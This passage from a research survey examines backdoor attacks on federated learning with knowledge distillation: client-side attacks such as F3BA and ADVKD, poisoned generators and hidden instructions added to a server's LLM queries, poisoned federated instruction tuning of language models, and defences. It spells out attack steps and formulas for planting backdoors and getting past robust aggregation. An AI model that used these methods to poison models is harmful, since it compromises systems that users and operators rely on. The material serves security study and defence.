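- The student's starting parameters contain no backdoor. FedDF does not ensure this, because its student starts from an average that includes malicious clients' parameters.

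The first condition is easier to meet when the student trains on sampled text than when it trains on logits, because only the sampled tokens have to match, not every probability. Real teachers meet it only approximately, and nobody in this work has derived a limit on how much of a backdoor a small mismatch can transfer. In the image tests, attacks with artificial triggers usually succeeded against the student at most a few per cent of the time when the transfer set came from the original domain. Attacks with natural triggers often still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

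An operator can check the condition directly only by comparing the teacher with a clean version of the same model. High accuracy on clean data does not show that the condition holds, because accuracy measures only the top answers and can stay high when a small share of them are wrong. Distillation on clean data is therefore a reasonable defence against an attacker who did not expect it, especially with sampled text, but not against one who chose the trigger with the transfer set in mind.

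## How clients can implant a backdoor in a distilled model

A federated server uses many clients as teachers, and the honest ones dilute a backdoor. When the only teacher had INK's high-contrast backdoor, students copied it almost perfectly. If four of 20 clients have that backdoor and the server averages all the clients' probabilities, the right class still wins on a high-contrast picture whenever the honest clients give it an average probability more than 0.25 above that of the attacker's class.

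Attackers can offset some of this dilution by making their models respond more strongly to the trigger. In the earlier invented example, one trigger word raises the probability of a French reply from 0.7% to 4.7%, and a student that learns this for three words replies in French 73% of the time when it sees all three. With four malicious clients in 20, the averaged target for one word is only 1.5%, and the student would reply in French to all three words about 7% of the time. If the attackers raise the probability in their own models to 21%, the averaged target returns to 4.7%, and their models still answer most of these prompts in English. A single malicious client in 20 would have to raise its model's probability to 82%, which anyone reading the model's replies would notice.

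This dilution affects only what passes through predictions. In a hybrid scheme, the backdoor can also arrive in the parameters.

### A student that starts with the backdoor

FedDF's student starts each round as the average of the clients' models, so an attacker can give it a backdoor before distillation begins, either through model replacement or through a weaker attack repeated over many rounds. Distillation then has to remove the backdoor using only clean inputs, with targets partly determined by the malicious models.

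The gradient gives it little reason to. Let $J$ again be the Jacobian of the student's outputs on the transfer set, $q$ its predictions and $\bar{y}$ the targets. Suppose the backdoor depends on a parameter change $d$ that has no effect on those outputs, so $Jd = 0$. The gradient's component along $d$ is then

$$d^T J^T (q - \bar{y}) = (Jd)^T (q - \bar{y}) = 0$$

A small step of plain gradient descent leaves this part of the backdoor unchanged, but the result is not exact over many steps because $J$ changes as the student trains. FedDF also uses Adam rather than plain gradient descent, so long distillation may damage a backdoor by accident. Pang and colleagues' cleansing method did not depend on accidental damage, because it first replaced a fifth of the weights with random values. FedDF has no such step, and malicious clients can restore the backdoor whenever the server selects them.

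Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, attacked FedDF. Four of their 20 clients were malicious, and the server chose participants at random. The clients trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, with moderately non-IID data. The triggers were 3×3 or 4×4 pixel squares.

Their own attack, F3BA, changes a few parameters by hand before training:

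1. The malicious client scores each parameter by multiplying its latest change by its current value. A weight that has gone from 0.4 to 0.3 scores −0.1 × 0.3 = −0.03. Low scores go to weights that are shrinking towards zero, which probably matter little for the normal task.
2. In each layer, the client selects the lowest-scoring 1% of weights, or 0.1% in fully connected layers. It flips their signs where this makes the layer respond more strongly to the trigger.
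3. While working on the first layer, it also adjusts the trigger's pixels to increase the response.
4. It trains the model on clean and triggered pictures, with a penalty for moving far from the shared model.

By choosing weights that matter little for ordinary pictures, the attack roughly selects the directions in which clean distillation pushes least.

On CIFAR-10, F3BA and two older attacks all succeeded against FedDF. The older attacks were the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which splits the trigger among the malicious clients, and Neurotoxin, which is designed to make backdoors last longer. On Tiny-ImageNet, only F3BA's backdoor persisted, while the success rates of the other two soon fell. This fall is weak evidence that distillation protects against backdoors, because DBA also failed on Tiny-ImageNet under plain federated averaging. Fang and Chen attribute the decline to honest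 clients' updates overpowering the malicious ones.

F3BA's success doesn't seem to come from its optimised triggers alone, although such triggers can fool even an unpoisoned model. When only two of the 20 clients were malicious and the server used Bulyan, a robust rule for averaging parameters, F3BA succeeded 10.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 after 100 rounds. That is about the rate expected from a model without a backdoor, since CIFAR-10 has ten classes.

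The experiment does not fully separate the effect of parameters from that of predictions. In the paper's appendix, the student starts from the new average, but in the main text's formula it starts from the previous shared model. A clearer test would reset the student to clean weights before each distillation, as Roux and colleagues' server does, and compare the success rates. Distillation also did not improve accuracy here, since without an attack FedDF reached 70.0% on CIFAR-10 and federated averaging reached 71.7%. A more thorough distillation might have removed more of the backdoor.

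### Backdoors carried by predictions alone

When clients share only predictions and the student starts clean, malicious clients can influence the student only through their outputs on the transfer set. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) compared two ways of using such outputs, with one teacher and no federation. A teacher with an ordinary backdoor had an attack success rate of 99.8%, but its student's rate was 0.2%, which is consistent with the filter argument. In the softFLIP attack, the attacker instead altered the teacher's soft labels for clean images, and the student learned the backdoor without training on any triggered images.

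The earlier gradient formula helps explain how this can work. Malicious clients with a share $b$ of the votes change each training step by $\eta b J^T(\bar{y}_M - \bar{y}_H)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar{y}_M$ and $\bar{y}_H$ are the average malicious and honest predictions. If $K$ is the Jacobian for triggered inputs, the student's logits on those inputs change by about

$$\eta\, b\, K J^T (\bar{y}_M - \bar{y}_H)$$

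The attacker looks for false predictions on clean images that would tilt this change towards its chosen class. Clean and triggered images pass through the same weights, so $KJ^T$ is rarely zero. The effect shrinks in proportion to $b$, so a successful attack by a single teacher does not show that a few clients among many could succeed.

*Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Knowledge Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (2026) describes FD-DBA, a backdoor attack by clients on schemes in which clients with different architectures share logits. Each attacker runs its own distillation to simulate how the backdoor will pass to the shared model, and can presumably adjust the backdoor until it survives. The attackers also optimise the triggers and divide them among themselves. The abstract reports high attack success rates on IID and non-IID data, with identical and mixed architectures, little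 loss of clean accuracy, and continued success against robust aggregation. It gives no figures and does not name the datasets or aggregation rules. It also omits the share of malicious clients, which makes the result hard to compare with the calculations above.

FD-DBA may well be the first attack in which clients plant a backdoor through their logits, and its claim to be the first backdoor attack aimed at federated distillation is defensible only in that sense. Fang and Chen had already planted backdoors in FedDF, but their clients uploaded parameters. *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2023) had planted one in a scheme where clients share only logits, but it contaminated the public dataset instead of using malicious clients. Tang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues had manipulated logits two years before FD-DBA, but their aim was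 to reduce the model's accuracy.

Splitting the trigger may contribute less to FD-DBA's success than its name suggests. In *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, Lian, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of distributed backdoors, none of which had compared attackers who split a trigger with the same number of attackers who each used the complete one. They made this comparison in 875 training runs. Adding attackers raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the set-up. When both versions were equally well tuned, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. Splitting helped when the pieces were in the corners of the image, but not in DBA's original compact layout.

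These runs used federated averaging on images, so they don't show whether the same results hold for distillation. When a model was trained on pieces of the trigger, its most effective single piece had a median of 86% of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19% when a model was trained on the complete trigger. A transfer set is more likely to contain something resembling one small piece than the whole pattern, which might help a split backdoor pass through distillation.

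### When a few teachers speak for all

Some servers give more weight to teachers that seem more reliable on a given input. This can raise $b$ far above the malicious share of the clients, and an attacker needs that to happen only on inputs that matter for the backdoor. The claims below about rules based on confidence and loss come from analyzing how those rules would respond, not from experiments.

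Fed-ET weights clients by the variance of their predicted probabilities, which gives confident clients more weight. Suppose four of 20 clients are malicious and the transfer set includes a picture with a natural trigger, such as sunglasses. If the honest clients are unsure about this picture and the malicious ones are certain of the wrong class, each malicious client gets more weight than each honest one.

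| | Right class | Attacker's class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each honest client | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Each malicious client | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Average with Fed-ET's weights | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.08 |

The malicious clients' share of the weight rises from 20% to 61%. Fed-ET then uses the winning class as the label, so the server would train on the attacker's answer. The loss term for clients that disagree would partly offset this. The malicious models can behave normally on all other pictures. The attack would work best on strongly non-IID data, where honest clients are often unsure.

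For each text, FedMKT uses only the logits of the client that reports the lowest loss. The server could catch false reports by recomputing the losses, but a malicious client can achieve a truly low loss by copying the reference answers, which every client holds. If it gives each reference token a probability of 0.9 and a token of its own choice the remaining 0.1, its loss is 0.11 per token, and the server would often select its logits.

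The reference answers limit the attacker's gain because they have nine times the weight of the client's logits. The combined target therefore gives the attacker's token a probability of only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A client could raise this to 0.1 by lying about its loss if the server did not check. It is not known whether either probability is enough to plant a backdoor, but the T-MTB results show that small, consistent shifts on individual trigger words can add up.

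FedGEMS has a similar weakness. It ignores clients that predict the wrong class and weights the rest by confidence. A malicious client that knows the public labels can therefore predict the right class with high confidence and encode the backdoor in the other logits. In FEDAUX, a malicious client could train its scoring classifier to give high scores to inputs that contain a natural trigger.

FedRAD favours teachers whose predictions are typical. It counts how often each client's logit is the median for a class, and uses these counts to weight the clients' parameters in the average. It also distils towards the median logits instead of the mean. Fang and Chen found that the F3BA backdoor attack still succeeded against it on both datasets. A backdoored model that behaves normally on clean inputs should supply the median about as often as an honest client's model, so it keeps its weight in the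 average.

### Distillation as the attacker's tool

In *A Knowledge Distillation-Based Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022), the server combines parameters without distillation, and the attacker uses distillation locally to make its update look ordinary.

The attack, ADVKD, addresses a side effect of relabelling. A picture of a truck with a trigger still shows a truck, so training the model to label it a bird weakens the parts of the network that recognise trucks. Honest training strengthens those parts, so the malicious update stands out. ADVKD therefore adds a second loss that pulls the malicious model's outputs towards those of the current shared model.

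In the cautious version, ADVKD-REG, the attacker uses the shared model's logits unchanged, including those for triggered pictures. This keeps the update close to honest ones but weakens the backdoor. In the stronger version, ADVKD-ENH, the attacker replaces the target class's logit with

$$l_{\text{right}} + \max(2R + g,\; 0.5R)$$

Here $l_{\text{right}}$ is the right class's logit on the clean picture, and $R$ is how far it lies above the lowest logit. $g$ is the lead of the attacker's class over the right class on the triggered picture, which is negative until the backdoor works. If $l_{\text{right}}$ is 6, $R$ is 8 and $g$ is −10, the new logit is 6 + 6 = 12. The attacker's class always ends up ahead, but the other logits still reflect how the shared model classifies the picture.

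Wang and colleagues used 100 clients with non-IID data and selected 12 per round. On CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, four attackers using DBA reached a success rate of about 90%, and ADVKD-ENH raised it to 98%. The difference was larger under Multi-Krum, which rarely selected DBA's updates. ADVKD-ENH still reached almost 100% when the distillation loss had a weight of 0.7. ADVKD-REG's updates passed the filter more often, but its success rate was only 60% to 80%.

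The best setting varied between datasets. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, only ADVKD-REG combined with DBA got past Multi-Krum, and only at a weight of 0.7. At 0.9 the backdoor became too weak. An attacker would have to find the right setting without knowing which aggregation rule the server uses. A hybrid server that screened uploaded models before averaging them might be exposed to the same attack, but Wang and colleagues tested only servers that aggregate parameters.

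### Language models

The closest evidence for large language models also comes from parameter averaging. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, studied federations whose clients are not malicious but train on public or crowdsourced data that an attacker has contaminated. Ten clients fine-tuned low-rank adapters for Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B, and the server aggregated the adapters for 100 rounds.

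One trigger was natural (the word "Firstly" in a question), and the other was artificial (rare strings such as "cf" and "tq"). The table shows results in per cent when 10% of the training data, spread over the clients, contained the backdoor.

| Dataset | Trigger | Vicuna, clean accuracy | Vicuna, attack success | Llama 2, clean accuracy | Llama 2, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | "Firstly" | 47.4 | 94.5 | 45.7 | 99.5 |
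| TriviaQA | Rare strings | 46.8 | 95.1 | 44.4 | 98.2 |
| SimpleQuestions | "Firstly" | 30.5 | 98.5 | 30.2 | 95.2 |
| SimpleQuestions | Rare strings | 30.9 | 98.1 | 30.0 | 92.8 |

The natural trigger worked about as well as the artificial one. Even with 2% of the data poisoned, the success rate exceeded 70%. Averaging offers little protection here because every client's update pushes the model slightly in the same direction, so the pushes do not cancel out.

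Dilution worked when only a few clients held poisoned data. With the poison ratio fixed at 10%, the backdoor's success rate was below 1% when one client in ten held poisoned data and above 60% when four did. The results are more favourable to existing defences than the abstract, which calls them "fundamentally ineffective". Krum and FreqFed, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in updates, kept the success rate near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients held poisoned data, but failed once a majority did.

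None of these studies tests a client backdoor in a federated language model trained by distillation, so we can only infer how far Zhao and colleagues' results apply there. FedCoLLM also averages its clients' adapters, so its small model would probably acquire the same backdoors. The large model learns from the small one only on the auxiliary texts, where a rare trigger such as "cf" may never appear but "Firstly" easily could. In FedMKT, if all the clients had trained on contaminated data, any client the server selected could pass on the backdoor, with no clean teachers to weaken it.

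## Poisoned transfer sets and compromised data generators

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by tampering with the transfer set, without controlling any client. This is possible in server-side distillation because the server computes every training step on that set, whereas in plain federated averaging it only averages the clients' models and needs no data. The filter argument depends on the assumption that no transfer input contains the trigger, but whoever supplies the inputs can add it.

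### Why servers generate their data

Many servers no longer collect this data but generate it with a large pretrained model. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-FL*, give the reason: suitable public data are hard to find, and nobody can say in advance how closely they must resemble the clients' data. Their method has four steps:

1. The clients tell the server the names of their classes. A language model such as GPT-3 expands each name into prompts, so that "airplane" becomes a large commercial airplane in a blue sky.
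2. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, turns the prompts into labelled pictures.
3. The server trains a model on these pictures.
4. The clients fine-tune this model on their private data by ordinary federated averaging.

With 100 clients and strongly non-IID data, GPT-FL reached 82.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.8% on CIFAR-100. Fed-ET, the best of the methods that distil on public data, reached 78.7% and 35.8%. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, for which Zhang and colleagues considered suitable public data too hard to find, GPT-FL reached 70.6%, compared with 30.3% for federated averaging.

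The image results may overstate how well the method works, because Stable Diffusion learned from a huge collection of web pictures that, according to Zhang and colleagues, covers nearly all the relevant public datasets. Generated speech was much less useful. A model trained only on synthetic voice commands had an F1 score of 26.2 out of 100, compared with 73.7 for federated averaging on real ones. Fine-tuning that model on the clients' recordings raised its score to 81.9, so even poor generated data gave a better starting point than random weights.

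GPT-FL uses the generator as an outside service, so the operator does not have to run a large model but also cannot inspect the generator. GPT-FL uses the generated data only to initialise the model. Other schemes also use such data for distillation, so a compromised generator influences the model in every round.

### Attacking through the generator

*Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (2023) introduced this attack, and two later studies by the same group developed it. In the more extensive of the two, *Foundation Models in Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2024), the attacker adds hidden instructions to the server's queries. The instructions specify a trigger, a target class and the share of examples to poison, and include a few demonstrations. A capable language model follows such instructions without retraining. For images, the language model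 writes poisoned prompts for the image generator. In an example from *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, the trigger is a tennis ball, the prompt describes a happy dog playing with one, and the label is "cat".

Rewriting the server's queries requires access to the server's software or to the service it calls. Poisoning the generator's training data would require less access, but *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found that language models trained on synthetic text strongly resist existing poisoning attacks, because the queries used to generate the text seldom resemble the poisoned examples and so the generator seldom reproduces them. The paper also presents an attack that overcomes this resistance by hiding the poisoned content inside harmless training samples, at points chosen to make the generator likely to reproduce it. Models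 trained on the resulting text had attack success rates close to the generator's own.

Li and colleagues tested a hybrid scheme. GPT-4 and the image generator Dall-E produced 10,000 labelled examples per dataset, and the server trained its initial models on them. The clients fine-tuned these models on clean private data and uploaded their parameters. The server averaged the parameters and distilled on the same generated examples, minimising

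$$L = \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(y, q) + (1-\alpha)\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar{p}\,\|\,q)$$

Here $q$ is the student's prediction, $\bar{p}$ is the softmax of the clients' averaged logits, $y$ is the generator's label, CE is cross-entropy and $\tau$ is temperature. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and $\tau$ to 1. FedDF's loss has no label term, so its server would not train on the generator's labels during distillation.

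The models were ResNet-18 for images and DistilBERT for news stories, and training lasted 50 rounds. In the cross-device tests, the server picked 10 of 100 clients per round (8 of 20 for CIFAR-100). In the cross-silo tests, ten clients took part in every round (five for CIFAR-100). The generator put a trigger into 20% of the examples in every class except the target class and labelled those examples as the target class. For CIFAR-10, this poisoned 1,800 of the 10,000 images.

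For comparison, Li and colleagues ran a conventional attack in which a malicious client scaled up its update by 300%. They also put triggered pictures into the server's distillation data to help the attack. The table shows results in per cent when all clients used the same architecture.

| Setting | Attack success, no attack | Attack success, client | Attack success, generator | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, generator |
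|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-device, CIFAR-10, IID | 3.9 | 4.0 | 96.4 | 66.3 | 63.9 |
| Cross-device, CIFAR-10, non-IID | 7.6 | 8.1 | 93.5 | 89.0 | 88.1 |
| Cross-device, CIFAR-100, IID | 0.5 | 7.3 | 89.6 | 31.0 | 30.4 |
| Cross-device, CIFAR-100, non-IID | 0.5 | 2.7 | 81.6 | 61.8 | 60.3 |
| Cross-silo, CIFAR-10, IID | 2.0 | 40.6 | 93.8 | 81.6 | 81.7 |
| Cross-silo, CIFAR-10, non-IID | 11.3 | 29.4 | 92.1 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
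| Cross-silo, CIFAR-100, IID | 0.3 | 63.9 | 87.3 | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| Cross-silo, CIFAR-100, non-IID | 0.4 | 19.6 | 83.4 | 61.2 | 60.9 |

(Clean accuracy is higher on non-IID data because each client's model faced a test set with the same mix of classes as its own data, often only a few.)

The generator attack succeeded 82% to 96% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.4 points. Success rates were similar, at 85% to 96%, when clients used different architectures, though their models differed only in having one to three extra layers before the output. On news stories in cross-silo federations, the attack succeeded 71% to 79% of the time.

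The comparison with the client attack is less reliable because that attack was weak. In the cross-device CIFAR-10 tests, the server would pick a given client in only about five of the 50 rounds, and a malicious client must scale its update by a factor of ten to fully replace an average of ten models. Bi and Li (2024), in *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration*, used two malicious clients out of ten and tuned the attack. On CIFAR-10, their client attack succeeded 96.5% of the time with IID data and 60.4% with non-IID data, compared with 40.6% and 29.4% in the table. A generator attack is clearly more practical against millions of phones, but in a small federation a determined client can do about as well.

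### The same attack on clients that share logits

*Unveiling Backdoor Risks* tested the attack on FedMD, using the poisoned examples as the public dataset for both initial training and distillation. The tests used either 50 clients, with a tenth joining each round, or five clients that joined every round. The figures are attack success rates, in per cent, with IID data. SST-2 is a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative.

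| Dataset | Cross-device, client | Cross-device, generator | Cross-silo, client | Cross-silo, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.1 | 98.1 | 83.1 | 73.0 |
| AG-News | 0.4 | 80.8 | 80.3 | 61.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.8 | 79.4 | 19.0 | 79.5 |

On text, an attack by one malicious client among five was more effective than an attack through the compromised generator. On non-IID news stories, the client attack reached 41.9% and the generator attack only 19.8%.

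The cross-device results for text again make client attacks look weaker than they are. Without any attack, 32.6% of triggered film reviews were classified as the target class, but with the malicious client only 0.1% were. This is probably because the public dataset contained triggered reviews with correct labels. They were included so that the malicious client could spread its wrong answers for them, but a client that trains on them with their correct labels learns to ignore the trigger.

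Using a fifth of the public data in each round reduced the generator attack's success by no more than 12%. Poisoning 5% of the examples instead of 20% still gave a success rate of about 75% on CIFAR-10.

### How initialisation and distillation contribute

In a cross-silo federation with IID CIFAR-10 data, Li and colleagues separately poisoned the generated data used for initialisation and for distillation. Poisoning only the distillation data raised the backdoor's success rate to 80% after about 40 rounds. When they poisoned only the initialisation data, the backdoor worked at first, but its success rate fell to about 10%, compared with 2% without an attack, as the clients kept training on clean images.

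The loss function may explain why the backdoor takes hold slowly when the clients start clean. At a temperature of 1, its gradient pulls the student's prediction towards the mixture $\alpha y + (1-\alpha)\bar{p}$. If α = 0.2 and the clients give the attacker's class no probability on a triggered picture, the mixture gives it 0.2. If the student learned this perfectly and the clients forgot nothing, the clients would return 0.2 in the next round. The mixture would then rise to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, and it would pass 0.8 after eight rounds. The experiment took longer, presumably because the clients' clean training undid part of each step and the server distilled for only five iterations per round.

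When the initial models already contain the backdoor, every honest client votes for the attacker's class on triggered pictures from the start. The malicious share $b$ is then effectively 1 on these inputs, although no client is malicious. With an unlabelled transfer set (α = 0) and clean initial models, the same calculation gives zero for the attacker's class. The formula doesn't explain why the success rate fell from 85% to 65% when Li and colleagues raised α above 0.6 in the full attack, since both terms of the loss then favour the attacker's class.

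The ablation suggests that a backdoor in GPT-FL's generated data would also fade, because GPT-FL has no distillation phase. This is only a guess, since the ablation used clean distillation, which may have helped remove the backdoor.

Results for classifiers may also not carry over to models that generate answers. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) studied a malicious server that fine-tunes a question-answering model once, just before releasing it. Fine-tuning on synthetic question-and-answer pairs planted the backdoor but badly damaged ordinary answers, while using public data from the same domain produced only a weak backdoor. Poisoning worked without visible damage only when the data matched the clients' own. In the scheme that Li and colleagues attacked, clients continue training after each poisoned step, which probably repairs this damage.

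### Why screening clients fails, and what limiting activations achieves

Most federated defences look for clients whose updates differ from the rest. Here every client starts from the same backdoored model and trains on clean data, so no client's update stands out. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure in federated fine-tuning of language models when poisoned examples are spread over all the clients. It screens examples instead of clients, using frequency patterns in the examples' gradients.

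Pruning happens after training and doesn't involve comparing clients. The clients run the model on clean private data and report how active each neuron is. The server then removes the least active 20%, because neurons that clean inputs rarely activate may serve the backdoor. Pruning helped more consistently than screening, but the attack still succeeded 62% to 87% of the time on images and 38% to 71% on text.

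Bi and Li, one of whom also designed the attack, limit the activations inside the model. A trigger typically works by driving some internal values far above their normal range. If a neuron's output usually lies between 0 and 3 and the trigger pushes it to 20, an upper limit of 4 removes most of the trigger's effect and leaves normal inputs alone. After each round of distillation, the server fits a vector of limits $z_l$ at four points in the ResNet-18 by minimising

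$$\sum_{x}\sum_{c}\big[\bar{G}_c(x; z) - G_c(x)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_l \|z_l\|_2$$

$G_c(x)$ is the original model's logit for class $c$, and $\bar{G}_c(x; z)$ is the logit with the limits in place. The first term keeps the model's behaviour on the generated data the same, and the second pushes the limits down. The server raises λ to tighten the limits if accuracy on the generated data falls by less than a tolerance, here 10 points, and lowers λ otherwise. The model's parameters do not change, and the clients receive the limits only after training ends, so that a malicious client can't adapt to them.

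The table covers the eight image settings with identical architectures.

| Defence | Attack success, range (%) | Largest loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6–96.3 | – |
| Clipping large updates | 45.5–95.5 | 12.9 |
| Clipping and noise | 43.7–96.3 | 18.5 |
| Krum | 79.2–96.3 | 44.4 |
| SignGuard (filters by the signs of updates) | 81.1–96.4 | 0.4 |
| Pruning | 63.0–84.8 | 1.9 |
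| Activation limits | 2.5–19.7 | 4.7 |

With mixed architectures, activation limits left attack success rates of 3% to 23%. Without any attack, the limits reduced accuracy by at most 1.5 points in the two settings tested.

The method needs no clean data, because the server fits the limits on the same generated examples that may be poisoned. This is its main practical advantage, but it also means the fitting can favour keeping the backdoor. About 18% of the CIFAR-10 examples carry the trigger and the attacker's label, so removing the backdoor completely would lower accuracy measured against those labels by up to 18 points, and the server would respond by loosening the limits. The first term of the loss also favours keeping the model's answers on triggered pictures. The defence still worked, but the experiments don't show how well it would work with a larger share of poisoned data.

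It also assumes that triggers cause unusually large activations. The generator attack in these tests used the standard fixed patch, but an attacker who knew about the defence could look for a trigger whose activations stay within the normal range. The limits were less effective against client attacks, for which Bi and Li tried three kinds of trigger. Attack success rates there fell from 60–97% to 22–41%.

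### Clean teachers and poisoned inputs

Removing the generator's labels does not make a transfer set safe. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Mitra and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a student whose teacher was clean, even when the student learned only from the teacher's outputs. The earlier proof about matching teachers does not rule out this attack, because the clean teacher itself passes the attacker's answer to the student.

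A clean teacher normally defeats a poisoned transfer set. If the attacker adds a white patch to a picture of a deer and labels it "frog", the teacher still classifies it as a deer, and a student that follows the teacher learns to ignore the patch. Ma and colleagues therefore manipulate the picture until the teacher makes the mistake by itself:

1. Starting from a picture of a deer, the attacker makes small changes to the pixels until the clean teacher answers "frog". To a person, the picture still shows a deer.
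2. The attacker adds the patch and checks that the teacher still answers "frog". If not, the attacker starts again.
3. The attacker puts the picture into the transfer set.

The pixel changes differ from one picture to the next, but the patch is always the same, so the student learns to associate the patch with frogs. At test time, the patch alone is enough to make the student label an ordinary picture of a deer as a frog.

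Ma and colleagues used a ResNet-18 teacher on CIFAR-10 and a student with about half as many parameters. The table shows the percentage of deer images with the patch that the student classified as frogs.

| Method of changing the pixels | Labels and teacher weighted equally | Teacher's outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| None, clean transfer set | 4 | 3 |
| PGD (many small steps) | 99 | 99 |
| FGSM (one step) | 68 | 24 |
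| CW (smallest change that works) | 13 | 6 |

Ordinary poisoning, which adds a patch and a false label but leaves the other pixels unchanged, succeeded almost every time when the student learned only from labels, and almost never when it learned only from the teacher. Ma and colleagues suggest that FGSM and CW do worse than PGD because they fool the teacher less reliably, or because the student learns to recognise the pixel changes instead of the patch.

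By default, the attacker prepared poisoned versions of all 5,000 training pictures of deer. With only 500 poisoned pictures, or 1% of the transfer set, the attack still succeeded about 75% of the time. Shrinking the student to 3 million parameters did not protect it. Clean accuracy was slightly higher under PGD than without an attack (81% against 77% when the student learned only from the teacher's outputs).

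In an experiment on ten ImageNet classes, Ma and colleagues used BigGAN to make the misleading pictures, gradually blending "Chihuahua" into "Egyptian cat" until the teacher changed its prediction. Students trained only on the teacher's outputs classified 90% to 94% of Chihuahuas with the patch as cats. The attack did more damage to a ResNet student, whose clean accuracy fell from 77% to 51%. Two of the three baselines were also high, with transformer (DeiT) students making the same mistake about 20% of the time after distillation on clean data.

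These experiments used one fixed teacher that the attacker could query. In FedDF, the teacher changes every round, so images made to fool one round's teacher may not fool the next. A malicious client receives the shared model each round and could use it to prepare images, but it would need a way to get them into the transfer set. Images that a server downloads once from a public collection are an easier target, but the attacker would have to prepare them before the clients' models exist.

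### When the teachers steer the generator

In data-free distillation, the server uses the client models to train a generator that produces the transfer set. Zhang and colleagues mention two examples, FedGen and FedFTG, which train a small generator on the server with no real data. A backdoored teacher can then influence the transfer set as well as its predictions on that set.

Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, explain how this happens. Several data-free methods search for inputs on which teacher $T$ and student $S$ disagree most, because the student has most to learn from them:

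$$\max_x \; \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)$$

The trigger is an input on which the teacher and student disagree strongly. Suppose the teacher classifies an image of a truck with the trigger as "bird" with a probability of 0.98, while the student, which has no backdoor yet, gives "bird" 0.02 and "truck" 0.95. The divergence is about 3.8, compared with nearly zero on an ordinary truck that both recognise. A search for inputs with high divergence can therefore arrive at something like the trigger even though nobody supplied it, and the student then learns the teacher's response to it.

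Hong and colleagues trained small image classifiers with ten kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10 and distilled each classifier with three data-free methods. Depending on the method, between three and eight of the ten backdoors had a success rate above 90% in the student. Distillation on 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images transferred none of them effectively. One of the three data-free methods uses small patches cut from a single large photograph instead of searching for inputs. It also transferred backdoors, so the teacher's outputs on unfamiliar inputs can be enough to transfer a backdoor.

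Their remedy, ABD (anti-backdoor data-free distillation), has two parts. The first relies on the fact that a backdoor often depends on only a few channels in a network's last layers. The server makes copies of the teacher with these channels shuffled. Shuffling ruins the copies' predictions on ordinary images, but predictions that depend on a trigger often survive. ABD therefore treats an input as suspicious if the teacher and its shuffled copies give the same prediction, and penalises the generator for producing it. If the inputs come from a fixed set instead, ABD gives the suspicious ones less weight.

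The second part works on the student near the end of training. The server searches for a single noise pattern that changes the student's predictions as much as possible when added to many inputs. If the student has acquired a backdoor, this search should find something close to the trigger. The server then trains the student to give the same predictions with and without the pattern.

The table shows results for ZSKT (zero-shot knowledge transfer), a data-free method that searches for inputs on which the student and teacher disagree. Each entry gives clean accuracy and attack success rate in per cent.

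| Trigger | ZSKT | ZSKT with ABD | Distillation on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid patch | 71.9 / 96.9 | 68.3 / 0.7 | 74.6 / 4.3 |
| Watermark | 82.7 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 22.5 | 77.5 / 11.1 |
| Small optimised square | 80.9 / 96.8 | 71.7 / 33.3 | 72.9 / 1.7 |
| Blended image | 77.0 / 74.4 | 71.5 / 23.1 | 78.0 / 4.3 |

ABD removed the grid patch almost completely but left the others working a quarter to a third of the time, and it lowered accuracy by four to nine points. Accuracy fell much more with patches from the single photograph, where ABD reduced the watermark's success rate from 100% to 21.8% but also reduced clean accuracy from 82.3% to 62.3%. Neither part of ABD is reliable alone. An unlucky shuffle left the watermark working 57% of the time, and the noise search by itself left the grid patch working 76% of the time.

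Hong and colleagues studied a single teacher and left groups of federated teachers to later work. When only a few clients' models have learned a trigger, averaging all the clients' outputs should make the disagreement it causes less obvious. Client models don't affect what an outside pretrained generator produces, so a server that uses one avoids the problem but must trust the generator's supplier.

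### Checking the data's origin and keeping clean data aside

Ma and colleagues conclude that protecting a distilled model means protecting the origin and integrity of its transfer set. For downloaded data, a checksum confirms that the server has the version its publisher released, but not that this version is clean. Generated data have no earlier version to compare with, so the operator can instead log the full queries that reach the generator. This log would expose the instructions added in the attack by Li and colleagues, but not poisoned parameters in the generator.

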